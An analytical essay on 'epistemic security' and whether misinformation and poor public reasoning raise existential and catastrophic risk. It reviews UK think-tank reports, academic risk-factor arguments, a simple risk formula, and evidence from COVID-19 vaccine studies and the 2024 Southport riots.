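The Southport riots did come after the report, by nearly four years. The closest match among the six scenarios is the one about xenophobic ethnic cleansing. Both involve people turning on a minority, but ethnic cleansing is a far larger event, and "dynamics resembling" is a loose phrase. A set of six broad scenarios will often include one that looks a bit like something in the news, so a fair assessment would also count the ones that don't. Britain has not had an economic collapse caused by rumours or descended into epistemic babble.

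*Modernising Elections* (2026) is the transcript of a hearing on 19 May at which the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee questioned Sam Stockwell of CETaS, a co-author of the January report. Stockwell described an expert expectation that turned out to be wrong, the widespread fear that a single sophisticated deepfake would appear a few days before an election and destroy a candidate or discredit the result. In the 2024 general election, he and his colleagues found only 16 cases in which deepfakes or other AI disinformation went viral, and only about 6% of voters in a poll could remember seeing a particular political deepfake. During the 2026 local elections, the Electoral Commission looked at 900,000 posts and found ten that were concerning.

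Stockwell did find harm. He described pornographic deepfakes of female MPs, violent comments against politicians whom deepfakes had targeted, and voters asking under political posts how they could know whether anything was real. These harms looked different from the dramatic story people had been telling. That difference seems to me the most useful lesson for anyone reading a crisis scenario, because the dramatic version is also the easiest for a workshop to write.

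### From catastrophic risk to a "democratic emergency"

The method stayed much the same between 2020 and 2026, but the reason for using it changed. In 2022 Seger described her research as a study of how epistemic insecurity "makes humanity vulnerable to catastrophic risks", and a year later she asked whether people who work on global catastrophic risks should prioritise the subject. These questions about catastrophic risk have little to do with whether Britain has enough local newspapers.

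Much of Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) concerns local newspapers. It lists four vulnerabilities: the mass digitisation of communication, weakened news organisations, a greater risk of foreign influence, and gaps in regulation. It recommends a new analysis of the threats, clearer responsibility within government, new and renewed regulation, support for domestic news, and better protection for elections and candidates, including limits on political advertising. The next general election is due by 2029, so the report's title reflects an electoral timescale, much shorter than the centuries over which existential risk is considered.

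The subtitle is about fortifying the "information supply chain" to tackle a "democratic emergency". The supply chain comparison draws attention to the people who gather and deliver information. A town that loses its only newspaper, for example, has lost a supplier even if nobody there has lied. The comparison also makes dependence on foreign companies easy to understand. But it doesn't fit the assessment of information very well, because people who receive goods don't have to decide whether to believe them, as the reader of Seger's nuclear text message did.

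Demos then built an organisation around the idea, the Epistemic Security Network. Hannah Perry, director of Demos's digital policy hub, led its launch in 2025, according to her Tech Policy Press profile, *Hannah Perry*. The profile describes the network as a policy platform and a home for collective efforts to protect democracy by strengthening information supply chains.

By October 2025, protecting democracy had become the definition of epistemic security as well as its purpose. CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling* summarises a guest report for Demos by Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin. They argue that epistemic security "defines the health of a democracy", and that democracies without it hollow out and finally collapse. In their framework, a democracy works only if its people can see and trust verification, deliberation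 and accountability. They treat the collapse of democracy as the disaster, so their argument doesn't depend on a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

Demos' *Epistemic Security*, published on 20 August 2026, goes further. It calls for departments to work together to secure information supply chains, "confront unaccountable corporate power", reduce foreign dependencies, revive trusted news and update regulation. It also offers a blueprint for a new government.

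The 2020 report was already partly about democracy, with "democratic societies" in its title and recommendations for democratic governments. But it treated good public information mainly as something a democracy needs to get through a crisis, while Demos increasingly treats it as part of democracy itself. Demos's January 2026 report falls between the two because it is still about crises.

The newer argument is easier to defend in one respect, because it doesn't need the last and weakest step of the original, the claim that rumours and fakes make human extinction more likely. It only needs them to be bad for British democracy. But the newer argument no longer supports the original conclusion. If the main harm is to British democracy, epistemic security has to be weighed against electoral reform and better schools, and the enormous stakes of existential risk are no longer a reason to favour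 it.

It is also unclear what the emergency consists of. In an article for The Independent on new polling about political deepfakes, Cooke (2026) quotes Azzurra Moores of Demos, who said that wide exposure and low confidence in spotting fakes were "setting the stage for a democratic emergency". This implies that the emergency has not yet arrived, although Demos had referred to it in a subtitle more than a year earlier. In July 2026 Perry (2026), in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*, defined it as a loss of faith in fairness, justice and security, together with the democratic system's failure to do anything about it. This definition covers much more than information, and Perry describes digital platforms as a catalyst for the frustration, not its cause. Ord's worry about risk factors drifting into general good works seems to apply here. There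 is a separate dispute over whether "emergency" and "security" are wise words for the problem.

### How did the government respond?

Demos got the government's attention. Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) reproduces a parliamentary question about whether the taskforce, a group of departments and agencies set up in 2022, had considered what *Epistemic Security 2029* meant for its policies. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied on 5 June 2025 that officials had been in touch with Demos to learn more and "consider any potential policy implications". He also pointed to the existing Online Safety Act. He didn't use the phrase "epistemic security" or commit the government to any of the five recommendations.

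The question dates the paper to 29 November 2024 and gives it a milder subtitle, about "strengthening democratic discourse for the next political era". Demos dates it from February 2025, so there may have been an earlier version. If so, the paper's framing changed from democratic discourse to democratic emergency within about three months.

A year later the government was still describing the problem in its own terms, mainly as something foreigners do to Britain. In *Foreign Interference in UK Democratic Processes* (2026), Hansard's record of a House of Lords exchange on 17 June, the government's reply is about espionage, political interference and "democratic resilience". But several of the weaknesses Demos lists are domestic, and so are the blunderers of the 2020 study.

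Some policies resemble what Demos asked for. Perry, writing as Keir Starmer was leaving office, credited his government with investing in local news, promising the BBC a permanent charter and planning to make trustworthy information more prominent online. She thought it had recognised the problem but "failed to meet its scale". Other people had been asking for help for local news and the BBC for years, so these policies aren't good evidence that the idea of epistemic security changed anyone's mind. The idea has certainly gained Demos and CETaS attention, as the session with MPs in May 2026 shows, but there is much less sign that it has changed a law.

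Perry asked Andy Burnham's incoming government to move the taskforce into Downing Street, chaired by the prime minister. She also wanted Ofcom, the media regulator, to enforce crisis protocols that are currently voluntary for platforms. Her request closest to the 2020 study was to add information crises to Britain's framework for civil emergencies, which would require officials to plan for a warning that nobody believes, just as they plan for a flood.

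## How is poor public reasoning supposed to make other catastrophes more likely?

People who call poor public reasoning an existential risk factor have to say which catastrophes it makes more likely, and how. A short version of their claim appears in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement for the Doomsday Clock, a yearly judgment of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In a passage quoted in the blog post *happy days* (2026), the Bulletin's experts warn that AI could supercharge disinformation, "undermining the fact-based public discussions required to address urgent major threats". Their examples of such threats are nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

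Public discussion probably doesn't matter equally to all three. Two papers from the same Oxford conference in August 2022 give the argument in more detail.

### Two versions of the argument

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen begin with advertising, which pays search engines and social networks to hold people's attention. These companies' AI systems promote whatever holds it, often content that makes people angry, and users see more and more of what they already agree with. The public becomes polarised, polarised people spread more misinformation, and propagandists exploit and deepen the divisions. Synthetic media make false stories more convincing and create a "liar's dividend", the advantage a wrongdoer gains when people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that these trends together threaten humanity's ability to make collective decisions.

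In this argument, poor public reasoning makes catastrophe more likely in two ways. First, divided voters elect representatives who won't compromise, so the legislature struggles to pass laws about any serious danger. Second, poor reasoning affects how millions of people behave day to day, which partly determines the course of a pandemic or of climate change.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put all this into a diagram, with AI on the left and lines leading to the sources of existential risk. Seven main colours mark different kinds of cause, such as an AI arms race, surveillance, or the carbon emissions from training large models. Blue marks changes in collective behaviour caused by AI's effects on information. Blue lines run from social media to biological risks, to environmental risks, and to a box of general factors such as bad political decisions. None runs to nuclear weapons, although they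 write in the text that the public's collective action can directly affect how severe the danger of nuclear war is.

The diagram has no numbers, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that comparing the effects by counting lines is "speculative at best". When they try it anyway, AI's effect on relations between states appears particularly important, because tension between states acts on five of their six sources of risk. They don't single out misinformation in the same way.

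Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, expect AI tools that tailor persuasive messages to each person, and they think these tools could do damage even if nobody misuses them. If many groups use them to promote many causes, the public could splinter into isolated "epistemic communities" that hardly talk to each other. People who know this is happening may stop trusting any source at all. Clarke and Whittlestone then imagine a pandemic more virulent than Covid-19, in which various actors spread falsehoods for their own ends. In their scenario, people take up dangerous practices, health services come under much more strain, and the outcome is far more catastrophic.

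Clarke and Whittlestone also describe how AI could help. Researchers had already used machine learning to predict how Zika and Covid-19 would spread, and AI monitoring might let laboratories prove that they are doing risky biology safely. In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone saw more reason to fear that AI would worsen public reasoning than to hope that it would improve it.

The two papers agree on a lot, but they draw on some of the same people's work. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite three works for their blue lines, including the 2020 Cambridge report and one of Dori-Hacohen's own. Clarke and Whittlestone cite the Cambridge report for their imagined pandemic, and an article by one of the report's co-authors for the claim that distrust of health advice probably caused vaccine and mask hesitancy. The papers explain the argument well but add little independent evidence for it.

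### Six ways for things to go wrong

Writers on this subject often say that misinformation makes "coordination" harder. That word covers several different problems, which don't all have the same remedy.

Seger argues that an unstable information environment makes emerging threats harder to identify. This matters most for dangers that grow step by step. If an epidemic doubles every four days, officials who spend 12 days dismissing early reports as rumours will face one eight times as large. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 article by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, similarly points out that the longer such a danger goes unrecognised, the further it can develop before anybody responds.

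The International Peace Bureau's *The Doomsday Clock is now set at 85 seconds to midnight* quotes the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa on disagreement about facts: "We cannot solve problems we cannot agree exist". Her claim is a little too strong, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. Somebody who thinks climate change is a hoax may still buy solar panels to save money.

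People can agree on the facts and still refuse to cooperate. Someone may accept that a disease is deadly but turn down the vaccine because they distrust the company that makes it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that cooperation is harder when people can't see who is breaking the rules. A false rumour that everyone else is ignoring a quarantine gives people a reason to ignore it too.

**Political deadlock.** Politicians may know the facts and still fail to act because their voters would punish them for compromising. Better information for politicians won't help much with this.

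**Distraction** can be deliberate, as with the smokescreen in Seger's example, but it also happens by accident. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention writers who worried that governments were focusing so narrowly on Covid-19 that they were neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation. This can happen even when the public is well informed about the danger that is getting the attention.

**Panic without a real danger.** A false belief alone can start a stampede or a bank run. Seger is especially worried about financial markets, which are highly sensitive to fear. Panic mainly makes a crisis more likely to start, whereas the other five problems mostly make people worse at dealing with one. A financial panic would not threaten humanity's survival by itself, so it matters to existential risk mainly if it leads to something much bigger, such as a war.

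### Where mass cooperation matters

The argument is strongest for pandemics. Quarantines, masks and vaccines work only if many people go along with them, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reasonably think this depends on trust in the political system. The mechanism is clear, though whether misinformation really weakened the response to Covid-19 is an empirical question.

It is less clear that misinformation could turn a terrible pandemic into an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive and rebuild. Public cooperation matters mostly in the second layer. To kill everyone, a disease would also have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and remote communities, whose isolation protects them more than the quality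 of public debate does. Public reasoning may also do little to prevent a pandemic that starts with a small group of terrorists or an accident in one laboratory.

Climate change also depends on what huge numbers of people do. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that the public and politicians must agree on the dangers and how to respond, and that algorithms promoting misleading claims make this harder. AI would be adding to an old problem, since they note that climate disinformation has a long history and has often come from those thought to be doing the most damage.

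Even perfect information wouldn't prevent every catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish "latent" risks, where people don't know they are causing harm, from "commons" risks, where they know but continue because others bear most of the harm. Climate change has been both. Honest news coverage can teach people that emissions are harmful, but a well-informed country that exports coal still gains by leaving emissions cuts to other countries.

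### Where a few people decide

In a nuclear crisis, a handful of leaders decide whether to launch, perhaps within minutes. The public doesn't vote on it, so the argument needs a different mechanism. *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020) offers one by imagining the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with social media.

In their version, amateur investigators find the Soviet missiles in commercial satellite pictures and publish them four days before President Kennedy would have known. The pictures go viral, and hostile governments and trolls cast doubt on the facts. News that a U-2 spy plane has been shot down gets out within the hour. When Kennedy rejects the military's advice to invade Cuba, angry Pentagon officials leak the invasion plan to change his mind. In reality, Kennedy had days to deliberate in private and could choose which of two letters from the Soviet leader,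 Nikita Khrushchev, to answer, which helped calm the crisis. In the imagined version, he may have neither the time to deliberate in private nor the choice of which letter to answer.

Bad information can affect leaders by leaving them less time to decide, by stirring up the public, or by reaching them directly. The direct route is quite plausible, because governments monitor social media to work out what their adversaries intend. Officials can also fall for their own side's propaganda. Jablanski and colleagues give the example of false Russian stories that American missile defence sites in Poland and Romania could house nuclear missiles for an attack on the Russian leadership. Russian arms control negotiators came to believe these stories and accused the United States of breaking existing agreements.

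Much of the damage in the imagined Cuban crisis comes from true information. The satellite pictures are real, the plane really has been shot down, and the leaked plan is genuine, so fact-checking wouldn't have given Kennedy more time. Jablanski and colleagues also admit that the causal mechanisms need more study, and that social media may reveal people's existing opinions more than it changes them. Their account supplies the link to nuclear weapons missing from the 2022 diagram, but it is much more about a few frightened leaders than about how a whole society reasons. It is also mostly about the chance that a nuclear war starts, since there may be little time to respond afterwards.

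False beliefs have no effect on whether an asteroid strikes or a supervolcano erupts. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to make no significant difference to natural extinction risks, apart from its general effect on politics. Officials and engineers would decide whether to deflect an asteroid, and they would need the public's money more than its active help. If the asteroid hit, survivors would have to cooperate to share food, so public trust could matter. But on Ord's estimates, natural risks are so small that even doubling them would hardly change the total existential risk.

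The risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, also depends on relatively few people: those at companies who build AI and the officials who regulate it. In the 2022 diagram, the line to this hazard stands for an arms race that leads developers to cut corners on safety, which could happen even in a country with a well-informed public. Public reasoning could still matter indirectly, because voters influence how governments regulate AI.

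### How much would poor reasoning add?

A simple formula shows what the argument needs. For each hazard, let *p* be the chance that it starts, and *q* the chance that, once it has started, the response fails badly enough for an existential catastrophe to follow. The total risk is roughly the sum of *p* times *q* over all the hazards:

total risk ≈ *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ

This simplifies a calculation by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who multiply three probabilities, one for each layer of defence. Here, *q* combines the last two.

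Suppose there are only three hazards, with these invented numbers:

| Hazard | Chance of onset (*p*) | Chance the response fails (*q*) | Risk (*p* × *q*) | Risk if every *q* rises by a fifth | Risk if only A's and B's *q* rise by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2% | 2.4% | 2% |
| Total | | | 4% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

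The three risks add up to about 4%. (This slightly overstates the total, because more than one catastrophe could happen. If the hazards are independent, the exact figure is 3.95%.) If poor public reasoning makes every response a fifth more likely to fail, the total rises to about 4.8%. If it affects only the responses to A and B, the total rises to about 4.4%, so the added risk is half as large.

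Poor reasoning multiplies *q* by a factor *m*, which adds (*m* − 1) times the risk from the hazards it affects. In the example, a factor of 1.2 for all hazards adds 0.8 percentage points, while a factor of 1.01 adds 0.04. The factor could be below 1 if AI's help with early warning and fact-checking outweighs the harm.

If one hazard dominates, it matters a great deal which hazards poor public reasoning affects. On Ord's estimates, AI accounts for 60% of the existential risk this century. If bad public debate makes pandemics harder to handle but has no effect on how companies build AI, it leaves most of that risk unchanged, even if it leads to millions of deaths.

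The formula leaves out the possibility that poor reasoning also makes hazards more likely to start, as in the Cuban example. If it raised every *p* as well as every *q* by a fifth, the two increases would multiply and the total would be nearly 5.8%. But no probability can go above 100%, so if people already have almost no chance of responding to a hazard, worse public debate can't do much more harm.

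Nobody has measured how much poor public reasoning multiplies other risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest adding numerical estimates to their diagram in future, but say this would be "both challenging and speculative". Clarke and Whittlestone don't give a number either. This is a serious gap, because two people can agree about every line in the diagram even if one thinks misinformation raises existential risk by a fifth and the other thinks it raises it by a thousandth. Past emergencies may help narrow the range for pandemics, but there is much less evidence for nuclear war or misaligned AI.

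### Could a ruined information environment be the catastrophe itself?

Herbert Lin (2019) made a stronger claim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that a corrupted information ecosystem multiplies the threats from nuclear weapons and climate change, and that online information warfare has also become "an existential threat in its own right". He feared a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic self-government, and anti-Enlightenment values undermine civilisation worldwide. In its summary of the article, *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, GZERO Media explains that people who regularly consume false information would lose confidence in the institutions that govern them.

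If Lin is right, the loss of shared truth is itself the catastrophe, so we don't need to show that it makes other catastrophes more likely. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe allows for this in principle, since it includes permanent dystopia. Lin's dystopia is worldwide and plainly very bad, but permanence is harder to establish, because something would have to stop people from ever getting out of it.

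History gives some reason to doubt that Lin's world of competing falsehoods would last forever. Modern science and democratic government grew up in societies that mostly lacked them, so people might well rebuild them after losing them. Some groups might also reason better than their neighbours, which would give them some advantages in farming, medicine and war. The robust totalitarianism that Dafoe feared is a more convincing case of permanent dystopia, but it would last mainly because of surveillance and the monopoly of force. Without something like that, Lin's scenario looks more like a global catastrophe than an existential one. He may have meant "existential" in the looser sense of a threat to civilisation as we know it.

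In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues more carefully for a similar conclusion. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

The main example is a story set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot. Years of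 disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, governments busy with their own crises can't organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story is useful because it shows how harms can interact, which adding them up separately would miss. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a real example on a small scale, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway, and two of them collided. Neither the attack nor the congestion alone would have caused a disaster of that size.

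But the story doesn't support Lin's stronger claim, because poor public reasoning is still only a risk factor in it. False information weakens Kasirzadeh's imagined society, while a cyberattack triggers the collapse and wars make it worse. Without the attack and the wars, 2040 would be a miserable year, but there would be no existential catastrophe.

The accumulative account shouldn't fail the definition of existential risk for being slow, because destroying humanity's potential gradually would still destroy it. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord describing an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, but the accumulative account also ends with a triggering event. The main difficulty is again whether the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected,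 as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere.

That reply supports the claim that a collapse could spread to the whole world, but it doesn't show that people could never recover. Covid-19 is a poor example of permanent collapse, since the world's economies and supply chains started working again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat it as an open and important question how likely a collapsed civilisation would be to recover. Kasirzadeh leaves others to work out the critical thresholds, the points at which accumulated damage becomes irreversible. Without them, we can't tell whether a society is close to one or in a temporary decline.

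Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker interpretation, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which allows for recovery. This version is much easier to defend, and a collapse that killed hundreds of millions of people would be worth preventing even if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt everything.

### Is everything a risk factor?

Ord's worry that almost any social problem could count as a risk factor is one of the better objections to the whole approach, but it doesn't show that the causal argument is false. Bad roads delay vaccines, so they probably raise existential risk by a tiny amount. The objection does show that we learn very little from calling something a risk factor until we know how large its effect is. A useful answer would specify the hazard, whether the problem affects its onset or the response to it, and at least roughly how much it multiplies the risk.

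Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply a test of this sort, though without numbers. They think AI's effects on cybersecurity affect existential risk only by changing relations between states. They accept that these effects could also change relations between states and citizens, but leave this out of the diagram because they don't think it is large enough to count as an existential risk factor. So they don't count every harm, although another researcher could easily choose a different threshold.

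Poor public reasoning is more likely than bad roads to weaken defences against many kinds of risk at once, because people need reliable information to respond to almost any danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend paying attention to such factors, but they say it is an open question whether working on them does more good than working on specific risks.

The objection is harder to answer when people defend "epistemic security" as a whole, because the term covers too many things to have a single risk multiplier. A campaign against a vaccine could make a pandemic worse in a fairly direct way. The closure of a local newspaper may be a loss to a town, but its connection to an existential catastrophe is so indirect that it would be hard to say which hazard it affects.

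## Did misinformation weaken the response to real crises?

In 2020 CSER wrote that inaccurate information, together with "the muzzling of important information sources", had damaged trust in health authorities and slowed the public's response to COVID-19. Its examples of misinformation included useless cures, stories that somebody was spreading the virus on purpose, and false claims about face coverings.

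It's often hard to tell why somebody refused a vaccine in 2021. They may have read a false story about it, but they may also have distrusted doctors and politicians for decades, or stopped listening after officials got something wrong. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public that masks wouldn't protect them, and by April the official advice was to wear one. A person who kept repeating the February advice was spreading misinformation that had come from the government.

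### Can a false story put people off a vaccine?

The best-known experiment is by the mathematician Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021). In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, the team surveyed 4,000 people in Britain and 4,000 in the United States. In each country, 3,000 people saw misinformation that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and a control group of 1,000 saw factual information about a vaccine (Dunning, *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*).

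At the start, 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. After they saw the misinformation, those shares fell by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points. At the time, scientists thought at least 55% of people had to accept a vaccine to reach herd immunity, the point at which a disease runs out of people to infect. A drop of six points therefore looked serious.

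But someone who moves from "definitely" to "probably" may still get vaccinated. About 30% of people in both countries were unsure but leaning towards yes, and in Britain most of them seem to have been vaccinated. By June 2022 about 87% of people there over 12 had received two doses, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 4 report* (2026), a summary by barristers who represented bereaved and vaccine-injured people at the official inquiry into the pandemic. That is close to the combined share who had answered "definitely" or were leaning towards yes in September 2020.

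The questions may also have exaggerated the effect. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) points out that Loomba's participants saw five false items and had to say after each one whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated. Participants who were asked the same question five times could guess what the researchers were looking for.

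De Saint Laurent and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiments better. In June 2021 they showed three headlines to 1,269 unvaccinated people in six mostly English-speaking countries. For some, one of the three was an invented anti-vaccine story, such as a Pfizer whistleblower's suspicious death in a crash. Others saw an invented pro-vaccine story, or only neutral news. The researchers then asked about vaccination plans among questions about exercise, screen time and charity. The headlines made no detectable difference to those plans. In a second experiment, true headlines for and against the vaccines didn't change people's plans either. In a third, repeating a false headline made people more likely to think it was accurate, but didn't substantially change what they planned to do.

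This doesn't prove the effect is zero. The first experiment was large enough to detect a small effect but probably not a tiny one, and a tiny effect can matter if a hundred million people see the story.

The research suggests that misinformation affects beliefs more than behaviour. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, describes very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. Few studies have measured behaviour directly, but one found that Italian media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunisation. This is better evidence of harm than any survey about a vaccine that was not yet available.

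There are far more correlational studies than experiments. The review *Conspiracy narratives and vaccine hesitancy* covers 106 correlational studies with a total of 215,646 participants, and in 105 of them people who believed conspiracy stories were less willing to get vaccinated. But the reviewers found no experiments on whether exposure to such stories caused people to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine. People who have already decided against the vaccine have a reason to look for a story that justifies their decision. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in conspiracy theories, so at least some of the influence runs from behaviour to belief.

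### The headline that 55 million people saw

Experiments show what a story does to somebody who sees it, but not how many people see it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) tried to measure both. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they worked roughly like this:

1. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of harm was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.
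2. They used ratings from ordinary people and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the American rollout.
3. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who had seen it.

The links had 2.7 billion views, of which 0.3% went to stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Per view, the flagged stories did more damage than the unflagged ones. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on how people react to fake news in conversation, reports that seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points. But when Allen and colleagues accounted for the number of views, flagged stories lowered intentions by only 0.05 points overall, compared with 2.28 points for vaccine-sceptical stories that nobody had flagged.

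The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story with a headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. The doctor did die, and the article included the caveat that the cause was uncertain, but most people on Facebook probably never read past the headline. The link got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined.

This study can be read as showing that misinformation was a minor problem or a major one, depending on the definition. Van der Linden and colleagues count anything misleading as misinformation, which includes the *Tribune* headline. If only false claims count, the headline is excluded, and the damage from misinformation on Facebook was very small. Under either definition, the most damaging item came from a respectable newspaper and did not require AI to write.

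Facebook shows flagged stories to fewer people, so the 0.05-point estimate covers only the harm that remained despite fact-checking, and it could have been much higher without it. The data also cover only links, leaving out videos and pictures that people posted directly. Allen told Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) that about three million more Americans might have got vaccinated without the unflagged stories, but called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It assumes that people act on the intentions they report in surveys.

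Still, the study weakens the case that a flood of AI fakes would be disastrous. If AI had produced ten times as many flagged falsehoods, and each had reached as few people as before, the loss would have been about half a point. Fakes would do as much damage as the misleading headlines only if they reached a much bigger audience or fact-checkers stopped catching them.

### People who already distrusted the authorities

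How badly a country did may have depended more on trust than on how much false content circulated there. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, after adjusting for factors such as altitude, season and national income. Infection rates were lower in countries whose people trusted the government and each other, but not in countries with high scores for pandemic preparedness.

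Bollyky and colleagues estimated that global infections would have been 12.9% lower (uncertainty range roughly 6% to 18%) if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40.3% lower (roughly 24% to 51%) with at least Denmark's level of trust between people. These estimates are right only if trust causes the difference, and Denmark differs from less trusting countries in many other ways. The researchers also couldn't explain most of the variation in infection rates between countries.

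Other researchers disagree about the larger number. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* uses surveys from 2002 to 2018 and links higher trust between people to fewer deaths. But *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* cites a study of 127 countries which found fewer deaths where trust in government was higher, but more deaths where trust in society was higher, perhaps because people wrongly trusted their neighbours to stay at home when ill.

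None of these studies measures misinformation. People have many reasons to distrust strangers or the government, some of them good. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *16 January 2025* (2025), Salman Waqar, a doctor, testified about historic mistrust of health care among ethnic minority communities and stressed that "these are not new issues".

The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, reported on vaccines in April 2026. According to Garden Court North's summary, she found that existing distrust of governments and health systems made some communities more susceptible to false information. If that's right, we can't neatly divide the blame between distrust and false information, because the same rumour does more harm where people already expect the authorities to lie to them, and removing it doesn't remove the distrust.

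Removing content can also make the distrust worse. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the barrister Anna Morris represented people who had suffered rare injuries from the vaccines or been bereaved by them. YouTube wrongly removed a video of her submissions as vaccine misinformation. In the inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett said that representatives of these people had often felt "silenced, ignored or treated as vaccine deniers".

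### Mistakes by officials

CSER complained that bad information slowed the response. In Britain, the most harmful delay happened inside the government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) blames all four of the country's governments for failing to appreciate the threat in early 2020, partly because of misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. The government did not introduce advisory restrictions until 16 March, and a compulsory lockdown followed on 23 March. According to modelling the inquiry cites, locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

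The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* addresses the inquiry's statement that modelling "has established" the reduction, which the inquiry put at 48%. The inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, describes the regulator's concern as one about too much certainty, and notes that the regulator did not dispute the conclusions about the timing of lockdowns. A model can't establish what would have happened, although few people doubt that a week matters when infections are growing quickly.

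One could call this a failure of epistemic security, since ministers didn't get, or didn't believe, reliable information about how unprepared they were. But it's very different from the kind of failure people usually have in mind. In early March the government hadn't yet told the public to stay at home, so there were no such instructions to ignore, and better moderation of Facebook wouldn't have brought the lockdown forward.

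### Southport, 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours people on social media were sharing an invented Muslim-sounding name for the attacker and saying he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. A website called Channel3Now, which looked like a news outlet, published the name as fact. The real attacker was born in Cardiff. The next evening rioters attacked police outside a mosque in Southport, and over the following week riots spread to other towns, where crowds also attacked hotels housing asylum seekers.

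Seger's point about officials' slowness has some merit. English law restricts what the police and press can say before a trial and gives suspects under 18 extra protection, so for three days nobody could officially name the suspect.

The police did say on the evening of the attack that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and the next day they said that the name being circulated was wrong. A riot broke out anyway. A judge allowed the press to name him on 1 August, and the worst riots came the following weekend. Faster official information might have prevented the first riot, but accurate information wasn't enough to stop the later ones.

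The false story probably mattered most in determining what rioters attacked. People who believed that a Muslim asylum seeker had murdered three children went after a mosque and asylum hotels. The story could only have this effect on people who were already hostile to Muslims or migrants, or at least ready to blame them, and plenty of rioters may not have cared about the suspect's supposed name at all. Some people used AI-generated images to stir up anger, but AI was not essential, because the central lie was only a name and a sentence or two of text.

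### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The worry in a confrontation between nuclear powers is that a fake might mislead someone who can order an attack. On 7 May 2025 India launched strikes on Pakistan in response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

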